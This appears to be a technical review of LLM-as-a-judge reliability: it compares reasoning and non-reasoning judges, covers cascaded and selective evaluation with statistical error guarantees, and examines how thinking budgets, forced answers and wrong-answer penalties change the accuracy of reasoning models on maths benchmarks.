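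Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It was mostly redundant on short factual questions, where the judge usually gave the same verdict with or without it. On some safety and knowledge tasks it reduced accuracy. In the failures the researchers examined, the judge had considered things irrelevant to the comparison.

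Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although they compared different models. JEV, which writes no reasoning, was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and answers with supporting evidence, but 14 points behind on maths and 28 points behind on logic puzzles.

Reasoning shown with an answer can also mislead the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested Qwen3 judges on answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without reasoning chains. The chains seem to be DeepSeek-V3.1's own, since the researchers also planted false sentences in them to see whether judges would still accept the answers. On one dataset, where only 36% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of them without the chains and 94% with them, so the chains apparently persuaded it even when the answers were wrong.

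### Does reasoning make judges better calibrated?

More accurate verdicts do not imply more reliable confidence. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking also made verdicts more consistent. When the two replies swapped places, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. That should make a score based on both orders less noisy. But consistency does not show that a verdict is correct, since a judge that always prefers the longer reply is also perfectly consistent.

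Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how writing a short explanation before the verdict affects a model's judgments. When GPT-4o chose between two replies on RewardBench, explaining first made it almost completely certain, and the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002. Its Brier score was always better without the explanation. For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the explanation improved both accuracy (from 69% to 74%) and the Brier score (from 0.214 to 0.187). These were brief explanations by chat models, and the probabilities came from a single chain, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models that state their confidence or about agreement across many chains.

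In Tian and colleagues' table, the ECE of stated confidence was lower for trained reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts. It was 0.121 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.362 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.310 for R1-Distill-Llama and 0.474 for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the difference comes from the reasoning models' higher accuracy. If all four models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was between 86% and 91%, and slightly higher for the reasoning model in each pair. Zeng and colleagues' results for competition maths had the same pattern.

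DeepSeek-R1's confidence carried information about individual verdicts, since its Brier score was better than that of a constant confidence. DeepSeek-V3's score was much worse than the constant's (0.37 against 0.25). But the prompt asked for the verdict and the confidence before the explanation, so DeepSeek-V3 had to give both without reasoning first, while DeepSeek-R1 could think beforehand. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of having any chain of thought at all.

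Radharapu and colleagues' comparison of J1 judges with their untrained counterparts comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because the untrained judges reasoned too. On JudgeBench, the ECE of stated confidence was slightly worse after training for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter judges and much worse for the 8-billion-parameter one. AUROC rose by 4 to 7 points for the two Llama judges and did not change for the Qwen judge. Training a judge to reason about verdicts therefore seems to help it rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones somewhat better in some cases, without making its stated confidence more accurate.

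The evidence on judges is more limited and more mixed than Yoon and colleagues' evidence on models that answer questions. A direct test would run the same judge with thinking on and off, ask for its confidence each time, and report both AUROC and ECE. It would report these separately for verdicts that require a derivation and verdicts that are matters of preference. Thinking might well help with verdicts that require a derivation, because checking a step can expose an error. It is less clear what a judge could check when people disagree about which reply is better.

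## How many verdicts can a judge give at a guaranteed error rate?

When asked which of two replies people prefer, judges with an error limit of 10 to 15% have typically given a verdict on between a quarter and two thirds of pairs, and on more in easy benchmarks. With a limit of 5%, two judges tested on MT-Bench gave a verdict on fewer than 8% of pairs. A judge that can search the web gives many more verdicts on whether factual answers are right, but the highest published figures for how often such a judge gives a verdict come without a valid guarantee on its error rate.

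### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Cascaded Selective Evaluation, the system that Jung and colleagues built around Simulated Annotators, uses cheap judges for easy cases. Its models were current in 2024 and are now far behind the best. A pair of replies goes through these steps:

1. Mistral-7B compares the replies, and its confidence is the average over five simulated annotators.
2. If the confidence reaches Mistral-7B's threshold, its verdict stands.
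3. Otherwise GPT-3.5 judges the pair, with a threshold of its own, and then GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 is also unsure.
4. If GPT-4 is unsure too, the system abstains and a person has to decide.

The researchers set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs, using the binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing. They set Mistral-7B's threshold first, then GPT-3.5's on the pairs where Mistral-7B had abstained, and then GPT-4's on what remained. They allowed a 10% failure probability for the whole system and gave each judge a third of it. The system's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates on the pairs they decide, so it can't exceed the limit unless at least one judge's error rate does. The chance of that is at most 3 × 3.3% = 10%.

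The proof treats the pairs left over for GPT-3.5 as a fresh random sample, although Mistral-7B's threshold came from the same labels. This probably matters little, because that threshold depends only on the labels of pairs above it or just below it.

The target on the TL;DR summaries was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data. The naive rule picks the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is below 10%.

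| | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, naive rule | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| All three judges, confidence of at least 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| Cascaded Selective Evaluation | 55.7% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 gave 43.5% of the cascade's verdicts, and the two cheaper judges gave about 28% each. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the cascade covered 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts there. When the replies in the calibration and test sets came from different models, coverage fell to 55.4%, but the cascade still met the target in 91% of runs. Auto-J, a benchmark that also allows ties, was harder. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of its pairs, and the cascade covered 42.6% with a target of 80%.

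The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one per judge and a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, the cascade covered 77.6% of pairs, and its API fees were 21.5% of the cost of asking GPT-4 about every pair. With five per judge and a target of 85%, the fees were 2.8 times the cost of one GPT-4 call per pair. Going from one annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, so one seems much better value. These fees don't include the cost of having people decide the remaining pairs.

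The reported error rates are closer to the limit than the method should allow. On Chatbot Arena, with a limit of 15%, an average of 14.2% of the cascade's verdicts were wrong. At 63.2% coverage, the cascade accepted about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs. A single binomial test with a failure probability of 10% allows at most 38 errors among 316 verdicts, or 12%, and three stricter tests on smaller groups allow fewer. The experiments may have used a less strict rule than the one in the paper, in which case the coverage figures are somewhat too high.

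### Do newer cascades keep the promise?

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran the same method with newer open models, again with 500 calibration pairs and a target of 85%. Both their cascades end with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives coverage, with the share of runs that met the target in brackets. That share should be at least 90%. HH-RLHF contains human preferences about how helpful and harmless replies are.

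| | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% (90.8%) | 52.6% (72.8%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% (90.2%) | 84.8% (74.0%) |
| TL;DR | 45.8% (73.6%) | 58.9% (59.0%) |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% (46.9%) | 42.5% (37.0%) |

The guarantee held for the cascades in only two of the eight cases. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the confidence scores, because the error rate did not always fall as confidence rose. But fixed-sequence testing is valid even then, and an irregular error rate should only reduce coverage. With token probability as the score, the first cascade covered 58.6% of HH-RLHF and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. However bad the score, a binomial test can't fail every time if the calibration and test cases are random draws from the same data. It seems more likely that the two sets differed in some way, or that the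 code did not follow the rule described.

Jin and colleagues propose a better score, from a small neural network trained to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. It raised the success rate in every case, but on HH-RLHF only to 51.6% and 42.8%. It also takes a lot of compute, because the network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under every possible selection from each annotator's five examples, which requires 155 prompts per pair of replies.

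Judges often have to choose among more than two replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested single judges on sets of ten, with a target of 81%. They report that the original method met the target in 48 to 70% of runs, and that versions with other confidence scores reached at most 79%. Their method first makes a shortlist that contains people's favourite reply at least 90% of the time, and the judge then picks from it or abstains. This method met the target in 90 to 97% of runs and covered 34 to 72% of cases.

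However, some of these figures contradict each other. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the original method's agreement averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it reportedly reached 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and spread, no more than about 13% of runs could have reached 81%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either method.

With judges from 2026, cascades seem to save money without improving much on the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades that begin with JEV. On seven evaluation datasets, a cascade matched the most accurate language model judge in its comparison at 5.6% to 46.8% of that judge's cost. One cascade was 3.7 points more accurate than the best single judge in its own test condition, but 1.4 points less accurate than the best judge overall. Escalation helps only if the first judge has low confidence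 when it is wrong. The stronger judges also made most of the errors that JEV made with high confidence, so escalating those cases would have corrected fewer than half of them.

### One judge, asked in both orders

SCOPE, from Badshah and colleagues, uses a single judge that compares the two replies in both orders. BPE turns the averaged probability into a confidence score. SCOPE accepts the verdict if the score passes a threshold set with the linear constraint, and abstains otherwise. Because it needs token probabilities, SCOPE doesn't work directly with commercial models that don't provide them.

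The researchers took 2,000 pairs without ties from each benchmark, set the threshold on half of them and tested it on the other half, over 1,000 random splits. With an error limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark in this table, which gives coverage:

| | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
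| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

Coverage is high on RewardBench mostly because the benchmark is easy. Qwen2.5-32B is wrong on only 10.6% of the pairs when it never abstains, so it has to abstain on very few. On JudgeBench, where the two smaller models are right only about 60% of the time, they cover 2.3% and 11.4% of the pairs.

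Coverage also depends heavily on the limit. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B covered 7.2% of pairs with a limit of 5%, 54.3% with a limit of 10% and 79.0% with a limit of 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 1.8%, 24.6% and 55.6%.

SCOPE needs few labels. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage was 36.0% with 50 calibration pairs, 49.9% with 200 and 54.8% with 1,000. Few labels are enough because the linear constraint requires almost no margin, but this also makes the guarantee weak. It holds only on average over calibration sets, and the published proof of even that has a gap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that methods of this type remain effective if the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds. SCOPE treats every observed score as a candidate, so using a short list of candidates instead might make it safer.

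Individual splits vary a lot around the average. Badshah and colleagues also ran SCOPE with Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare replies. On MT-Bench its average error rate was 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the error rates are roughly normally distributed, almost half of the splits were above 10% and about one in six were above 12%. Some of this variation comes from chance in the test half, but a user who sets one threshold should still expect to exceed the limit fairly often.

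The averages also seem to count a split as having no errors when the judge abstained on everything. That makes little difference at 50% coverage, but at very low coverage it can make the verdicts look more accurate than they are, as with Qwen2.5-7B's average error rate of 5.2% on JudgeBench.

Badshah and colleagues' comparisons of SCOPE with other methods don't isolate the effect of the linear constraint. Qwen2.5-7B covered 2.4 times as many MT-Bench pairs with SCOPE as with the naive rule, but the naive rule used a different score, the token probability from one ordering of each pair. With the same score, the naive rule would accept at least as many pairs as the linear constraint because it allows one more error, so the gain must come from SCOPE's better score. SCOPE also covered more pairs than Jung and colleagues' method applied to a single judge, which covered only 17 to 23%. In that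 test, confidence could take only three values, so the threshold could do little more than accept or reject unanimous verdicts.

### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be unsure of a factual answer because it lacks the fact, and more information could then settle the matter. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues let the judge search the web before it gives up:

1. The judge reads a question and a candidate answer, and decides from memory whether the answer is true or false. Its confidence comes from the token probabilities of those two words.
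2. If the confidence passes the first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge decide again.
4. If the new confidence passes a second threshold, the new verdict stands. If not, the system abstains.

The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, answers from two candidate models, and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used half of the questions to set the two thresholds with the binomial bound, at a failure probability of 5%. The table shows results for a 20% error limit when Qwen3-8B both answered the questions and judged the answers. The last column includes a Bonferroni correction for searching over pairs of thresholds.

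| | Error rate with search, no abstention | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 12% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 16% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 21% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

With search results in every prompt, the judge's error rate on PopQA and TriviaQA was already below 20%, so it had no need to abstain. Its full coverage on these datasets therefore doesn't show how well it can abstain. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, abstaining lowered the error rate from 21% and 24% to 18%.

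Stricter error limits cut coverage sharply. With a limit of 10%, the same judge covered 87% of PopQA and 63% of TriviaQA, but only 2% of Natural Questions and 4% of HotpotQA. With a limit of 5%, it covered 12% of TriviaQA and none of the other datasets. Across all combinations of candidate, judge and dataset, coverage at the 5% limit was at most 21% and usually close to zero.

A better confidence score can recover much of the lost coverage. When the researchers also fine-tuned the judge to predict whether its verdicts were right, coverage rose from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at the 10% error limit, and from zero to 71% on PopQA at the 5% limit. The training used the calibration set, with cross-validation, so the proof for independent cases doesn't strictly apply.

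### Does the guarantee cover the thresholds in use?

The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does not cover thresholds chosen by trying up to a million pairs, so the uncorrected figures have no valid guarantee. The correction reduces coverage less at looser error limits. At a 25% limit, coverage on Natural Questions drops only from 100% to 80%.

The correction is far stricter than necessary. Suppose the judge accepts 820 of 1,000 calibration cases and the limit is 20%. The binomial bound allows an observed error rate of 17.6% for one fixed pair of thresholds, about 16% if the user tests 20 pairs, and about 13% for a million pairs. Badshah and colleagues argue that the coverage a judge could validly achieve is much closer to the uncorrected figures. That is plausible for a short list of pairs chosen beforehand, but they did not test one. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective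 Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a guarantee for pairs of thresholds chosen by search, which might also help.

The reported error rates don't show whether the uncorrected method is safe. The guarantee requires at least 95% of calibration sets to give a safe threshold, but the paper reports the mean and standard deviation of the error rate over 100 splits. With a mean of 18%, a limit of 20% and a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points, a noticeable share of splits could be over the limit. Jung and colleagues report the share of runs that met the target, which is a much better test of this kind of guarantee.

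*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which the researchers used the naive rule to set a threshold on 200 cases, then applied it unchanged to new cases. The target error rate among accepted decisions was 10%, but the actual rate was 9.2% on the original cases and 14.0% on the new ones. Requiring an upper confidence bound below 10% would have ruled out the threshold, since the bound was 11.6% on the original cases. The true error rate seems to have been higher than even that bound, perhaps because the system makes five decisions about each case and errors within a case tend to occur together, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of decisions.

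### How much does the evidence from the web help?

The large gains from searching may come more from the second prompt than from the search results. Badshah and colleagues ran the second step with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA, with an error limit of 20%, coverage was 5% without a second step, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. The paper's text gives 7% as the highest coverage without evidence, but its table shows 57% for the empty prompt. The 7% came from asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct. With a limit of 10%, coverage was higher with the empty prompt (9%) than with real results (4%).

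One possible explanation is that a judge rejects more answers when it sees no supporting evidence, which would make it more accurate if the candidate model is often wrong. The search results contributed more on TriviaQA, where coverage was 59% without a second step, 83% with the empty prompt and 100% with search results. Natural Questions had no empty-prompt control, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 7% to 82% came from evidence.

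Real search results corrected some clear mistakes. For example, Qwen3-14B confirmed from memory that the flag of Chad is plain green, but changed its verdict after a search result described Libya's former flag. But web results also lowered Qwen3-8B's confidence on 14 to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, often because the results were only partly relevant or disagreed with each other. The second threshold is meant to catch such cases.

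### Who decides which verdicts are right?

In most of these results, the labels used as ground truth came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which checked whether each candidate answer meant the same as the dataset's reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with Qwen2.5-7B, which can differ from how often the judge is wrong. Three of the four judges are also Qwen models, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and a shared mistake counts as a correct verdict.

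The choice of labels greatly affected coverage on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on PopQA. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 20% error limit, coverage on Natural Questions was 81% with labels from Qwen2.5-7B, 11% when an answer had to match a reference exactly, and 0% when the labels were based on word overlap. Text matching can reject correct answers that are worded differently, so the two low figures probably understate what the judge can do. But the 81% figure is only as reliable as Qwen2.5-7B's labels, and a sample of human labels would show how far to trust it.

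### Do the thresholds survive changes in the search results?

Search results change, so a threshold set on one month's results may not suit the next month's. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later, with Qwen3-8B as both candidate and judge. On average, only 47% of the distinct pages in the two top-three lists for a TriviaQA question appeared in both lists, and only 40% did for a HotpotQA question.

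With the old thresholds, average error rates still stayed below all five limits, from 5% to 25%. Coverage of TriviaQA at the 10% limit rose from 63% to 68%, and coverage of HotpotQA at the 20% limit fell from 74% to 72%. Different pages apparently contained evidence of about the same quality.

This is encouraging for questions with settled answers, which make up most of both datasets. The test kept the same questions, candidate answers and judge, so it provides little evidence about news or other topics where the facts change. It also used the uncorrected thresholds, and the results are again only averages over splits.

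## How does a limit on thinking change which answers are safe to give?

A confidence threshold that is safe at one token limit can be unsafe at another, because longer thinking pushes more answers over the threshold, including wrong ones. Forcing a model to answer at its limit recovers many right answers, but also produces wrong answers to problems it would otherwise have left unfinished. Withholding the least certain answers can then keep wrong answers to a few percent of all problems, but in one such system, about a quarter of the answers it did give to hard problems were wrong.

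### Letting a reasoning model refuse

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested how longer thinking affects a model that may decline to answer. They gave the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME maths competition to two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's distilled R1-32B and s1-32B. They set thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens and enforced them with budget forcing, which adds "Wait" to the chain of thought if the model tries to stop early, then ends the thinking and makes the model answer when the budget runs out.

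The researchers used the probability of the whole answer as the confidence score, which they computed by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every answer was a three-digit number, so differences in length could not distort the score. They compared confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0, the model always answers.

With no threshold, accuracy rose with the budget. With a threshold of 0.95, the models answered few problems at small budgets and got nearly all of those right. At larger budgets they answered more problems, but sometimes got a lower share of them right. They were now also answering problems they had previously refused, so the lower share does not mean that the models got worse.

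R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose with the budget, even as it found more of them. Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more thinking can help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Their evidence is limited because they did not report AUROC, and more wrong answers evidently passed the 0.95 threshold too. With only 30 problems, the accuracy at small budgets may also depend on a few answers. The results do show that the error rate at a fixed threshold changes with the budget. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' advice to refit the temperature for each budget.

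A model can inflate its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering very few, so the researchers also scored the models under three sets of odds. The last column gives the break-even point from Chow's rule.

| | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer | Worth answering if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam odds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Jeopardy odds | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
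| High-stakes odds | 1 | 0 | −20 | 95.2% |

At exam odds, R1-32B and s1-32B improved about equally with more thinking. At Jeopardy odds, both scored much better with the 0.95 confidence threshold than when they answered everything, and R1-32B was well ahead at large budgets. s1-32B's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a difference that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

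*AA-Omniscience* (2025) applies the same odds to 6,000 factual questions. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. The current version still has no penalty for refusing, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

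### When more thinking lowers the score

When wrong answers are penalized, the best thinking budget can be well below the maximum. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models work on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for up to 32,000 tokens. Every 1,000 tokens, they checked what answer the model would give and measured its certainty as the lowest probability of any token in that answer. The model stopped and answered once its certainty reached a threshold, and abstained if it never did.

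The researchers report scores for several penalties, so we can calculate how many answers were right and wrong. The table shows averages over 64 runs. The rows with abstention use a threshold of 0.99 and 31,000 tokens.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, always answers | 14.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, may abstain | 14.0 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, always answers | 22.2 | 7.8 | 0 |
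| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, may abstain | 21.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B almost always reached 99% certainty eventually, but about half of the answers it then gave were wrong. At Jeopardy odds, its score fell from a peak of 6.9 at 11,000 tokens to −0.8 over the next 20,000 tokens, so it must have added about 8 more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers mostly appeared within the first 10,000 tokens, while certainty kept rising towards 100%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score fell much less, from 18.0 at 20,000 tokens to 17.3.

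Nogueira and colleagues chose the best budgets after seeing the results on the same 30 problems, so the best budgets may differ for other problems. But the pattern suggests that answers that reach the threshold slowly deserve less trust than answers that reach it quickly.

### Setting the stopping point from an error limit

A user can choose an error limit instead of a thinking budget, and use labelled examples to determine when the model should stop. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds. The model stops and answers when its confidence rises above the upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model also gives up if its confidence isn't growing fast enough.

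The method sets the upper threshold using an upper confidence bound on the share of all problems, answered or not, where the model stops confidently and gives a wrong answer. In tests of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, the error rate stayed below the limit with only 50 labelled examples. Without the bound's allowance for sampling error, the error rate often exceeded the limit on individual splits of the data.

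The lower threshold saved the most tokens when the model couldn't solve at least half of the problems. With only an upper threshold, the model used the maximum budget on many of these problems because its confidence never got high enough to stop. The proof assumes that the error rate either only rises or only falls as each threshold increases, which is hard to verify. The researchers also set the thresholds one after the other, and acknowledge that this makes the method somewhat less rigorous in theory.

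### Right, wrong or unfinished

When a hard limit covers all tokens, including the written answer, an attempt can be right, wrong or unfinished. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with three attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip and gave the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

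Accuracy among finished responses is a poor guide to the effect of a limit, because the limit changes which responses finish. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate the chance of each outcome at every limit, using methods from survival analysis, which can handle studies that end while some patients are still alive. They then used these estimates to choose a model and a token limit for each maths problem in advance. At hypothetical prices, this cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong reference, while the share of problems solved fell from 97.3% to 96.4%.

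An operator can also force the model to answer from its reasoning so far, but this can be less accurate than having it answer without explicit reasoning. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of problems right when it had to stop reasoning at half its token budget, but 53% with no explicit reasoning. The effect depends on the model, since Grok still got 80 to 90% right with 30% of the budget.

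Chen and Li found that forcing helped Qwen3-8B solve more problems but made its answers less reliable. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the unforced model rarely finished, and it answered 7.6% of problems from the DAPO maths collection correctly and 0.4% wrongly. The forced version, which split the tokens evenly between thinking and a written solution, answered 28.6% correctly and 10.6% wrongly. The share of given answers that were wrong therefore rose from 5% to 27%.

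The paper's method, Tail-CRC, is meant to keep the extra right answers without the extra wrong ones. It trains the model to solve problems within the limit, using reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. It then scores each answer from its token probabilities and uses conformal risk control (the "CRC" in the name) to withhold answers whose scores are too high.

### Why not penalise wrong answers in training?

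Penalizing wrong answers may make a model more careful, but Chen and Li argue that it can also stop a weak model from attempting hard problems, and so from learning to solve them.

Their training method samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and an unfinished response earns 0. The table shows how far each outcome's reward is above or below the average in two hypothetical groups of eight attempts, with and without a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

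| | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 wrong, 4 unfinished; no penalty | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 right, 3 wrong, 4 unfinished; penalty | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 wrong, 4 unfinished; no penalty | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 wrong, 4 unfinished; penalty | – | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With the penalty, training reinforces running out of tokens in both groups, even though the second group has no right answer to learn from. Without the penalty, the second group has no effect on training.

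More generally, let $p_R$ and $p_W$ be the chances of a right and a wrong answer to a problem, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty. An unfinished response is better than the average attempt when:

$$\frac{p_R}{p_R+p_W} < \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, training favours not answering when fewer than half of the submitted answers are right. With a penalty of 0.25, that threshold falls to 20%. The threshold applies to each problem separately, so training can favour not answering hard problems even if the model does well on average.

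To show how this could halt learning, the paper describes a simple model of training in which $a$ is the chance of attempting an answer and $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(1-a)\bigl[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\bigr] \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \kappa(1+\lambda)\,a\,q(1-q)$$

Here $\kappa$ is how fast skill improves relative to the willingness to attempt. Skill grows only through attempts, and attempts become rarer while $q$ is below the break-even point. With $\lambda = 1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and an initial success rate of 20%, the outcome depends on whether the model initially attempts more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 50%, the attempt rate and success rate both rise towards 100%, but if it starts at 25%, the attempt rate falls towards zero and the success rate levels off at about 31%. Without a penalty, both rates always rise towards 100%.

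The result depends on the equations, which are an assumption about how training works. Chen and Li show that under another standard assumption, the chance of a right answer always rises towards 100%, and a penalty speeds this up. However, Arora and colleagues observed a similar trap in real training when they rewarded a small network for abstaining.

In the experiment, the penalty seems to have kept the model from improving rather than made it answer less often. The version trained with a penalty of 1 answered 29.4% of DAPO problems correctly and 10.2% wrongly, almost the same as before training. The version trained on correctness alone answered 41.4% correctly and 18.9% wrongly. During training, the share of unfinished responses fell from 64% to 47% in one run without the penalty, but only from 65% to 63% with it. Before training, about 73% of the model's submitted answers to the DAPO test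 problems were right, so the penalty could have made silence the better choice only on the harder problems. Each penalty variant was trained only once.

Adding an explicit option to abstain did not help much. The model used it on 0.6% of DAPO problems and 10% of problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection it was not trained on.

### Scoring an answer by its most surprising tokens

After training, the model no longer changes, and the question is which of its answers to withhold. The surprise of a token is $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3. Chen and Li sort the $L$ tokens that the model writes after it stops thinking from most to least surprising, and average the top tenth:

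$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \ell_{(t)}, \qquad k = \lceil 0.1\,L \rceil$$

For a 200-token written solution, the score is the average surprise of the 20 least expected tokens. A lower score means higher confidence. Computing it requires only one response and its token probabilities, which many commercial services return.

The tail score covers the whole written solution because the final answer alone provides little information. By the time the trained model writes its final answer to a DAPO problem, it typically gives that answer a probability above 99.9999%. On Omni-MATH, with Qwen3-8B at the 4,000-token limit, the final answer's surprise had an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.756 for the tail score.

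Two examples show how the scores differ. The model correctly answered −(2 + √3) to one problem and wrongly answered 3 to another, whose answer was 6. A cutoff on the final answer's surprise rejected the correct answer and accepted the wrong one, because a single digit is easy to write confidently. The tail score did the opposite, but in another case it accepted the answer 964 to a problem whose answer was 80.

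Summing the surprise of all tokens works badly because it makes long solutions look uncertain. In one setting the sum had an AUROC of 0.111, meaning it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 89% of the time. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem, as does the tail score, which uses only the most surprising tenth. The average and the tail score each had the higher AUROC in 18 of 36 comparisons, so focusing on the most surprising tokens doesn't seem essential.

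Chen and Li began using the tail score after Qwen3-8B missed its targets in a preregistered test that used the final answer's surprise. They then preregistered a test of the tail score on Omni-MATH problems they had not used before, so its advantage there is unlikely to be due to hindsight.

### What the guarantee covers

The cutoff for Omni-MATH is based on 300 labelled problems and a risk level of α = 0.065. The conformal rule puts the cutoff at the 19th most confident wrong answer, so at most 18 wrong calibration answers pass. On average over calibration sets, the system answers at most 19/301, or 6.3%, of new problems wrongly.

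The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the shares of all problems answered correctly and wrongly, with the selective error rate in brackets.

| | DAPO, 4,000 tokens | DAPO, 8,000 tokens | Omni-MATH, 4,000 tokens | Omni-MATH, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not forced to answer | 7.6 / 0.4 (5%) | 35.4 / 0.8 (2%) | 10.0 / 1.7 (15%) | 17.7 / 5.0 (22%) |
| Forced | 28.6 / 10.6 (27%) | 53.2 / 14.6 (22%) | 22.7 / 18.7 (45%) | 31.0 / 31.3 (50%) |
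| Forced and trained | 41.4 / 18.9 (31%) | 57.5 / 26.4 (31%) | 29.3 / 30.3 (51%) | 38.8 / 41.8 (52%) |
| Tail-CRC | 33.9 / 7.1 (17%) | 39.1 / 5.9 (13%) | 16.7 / 5.8 (26%) | 18.0 / 6.5 (27%) |

At the 4,000-token limit on DAPO, Tail-CRC gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than forcing alone. Its overall wrong-answer rate was 7.1%, slightly above the error limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average. Across 2,000 random splits of the DAPO data, the rate averaged 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

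On Omni-MATH at the same token limit, the cutoff reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems. But for 1,000 such problems, the model would give about 225 answers, and about 58 of them (26%) would be wrong.

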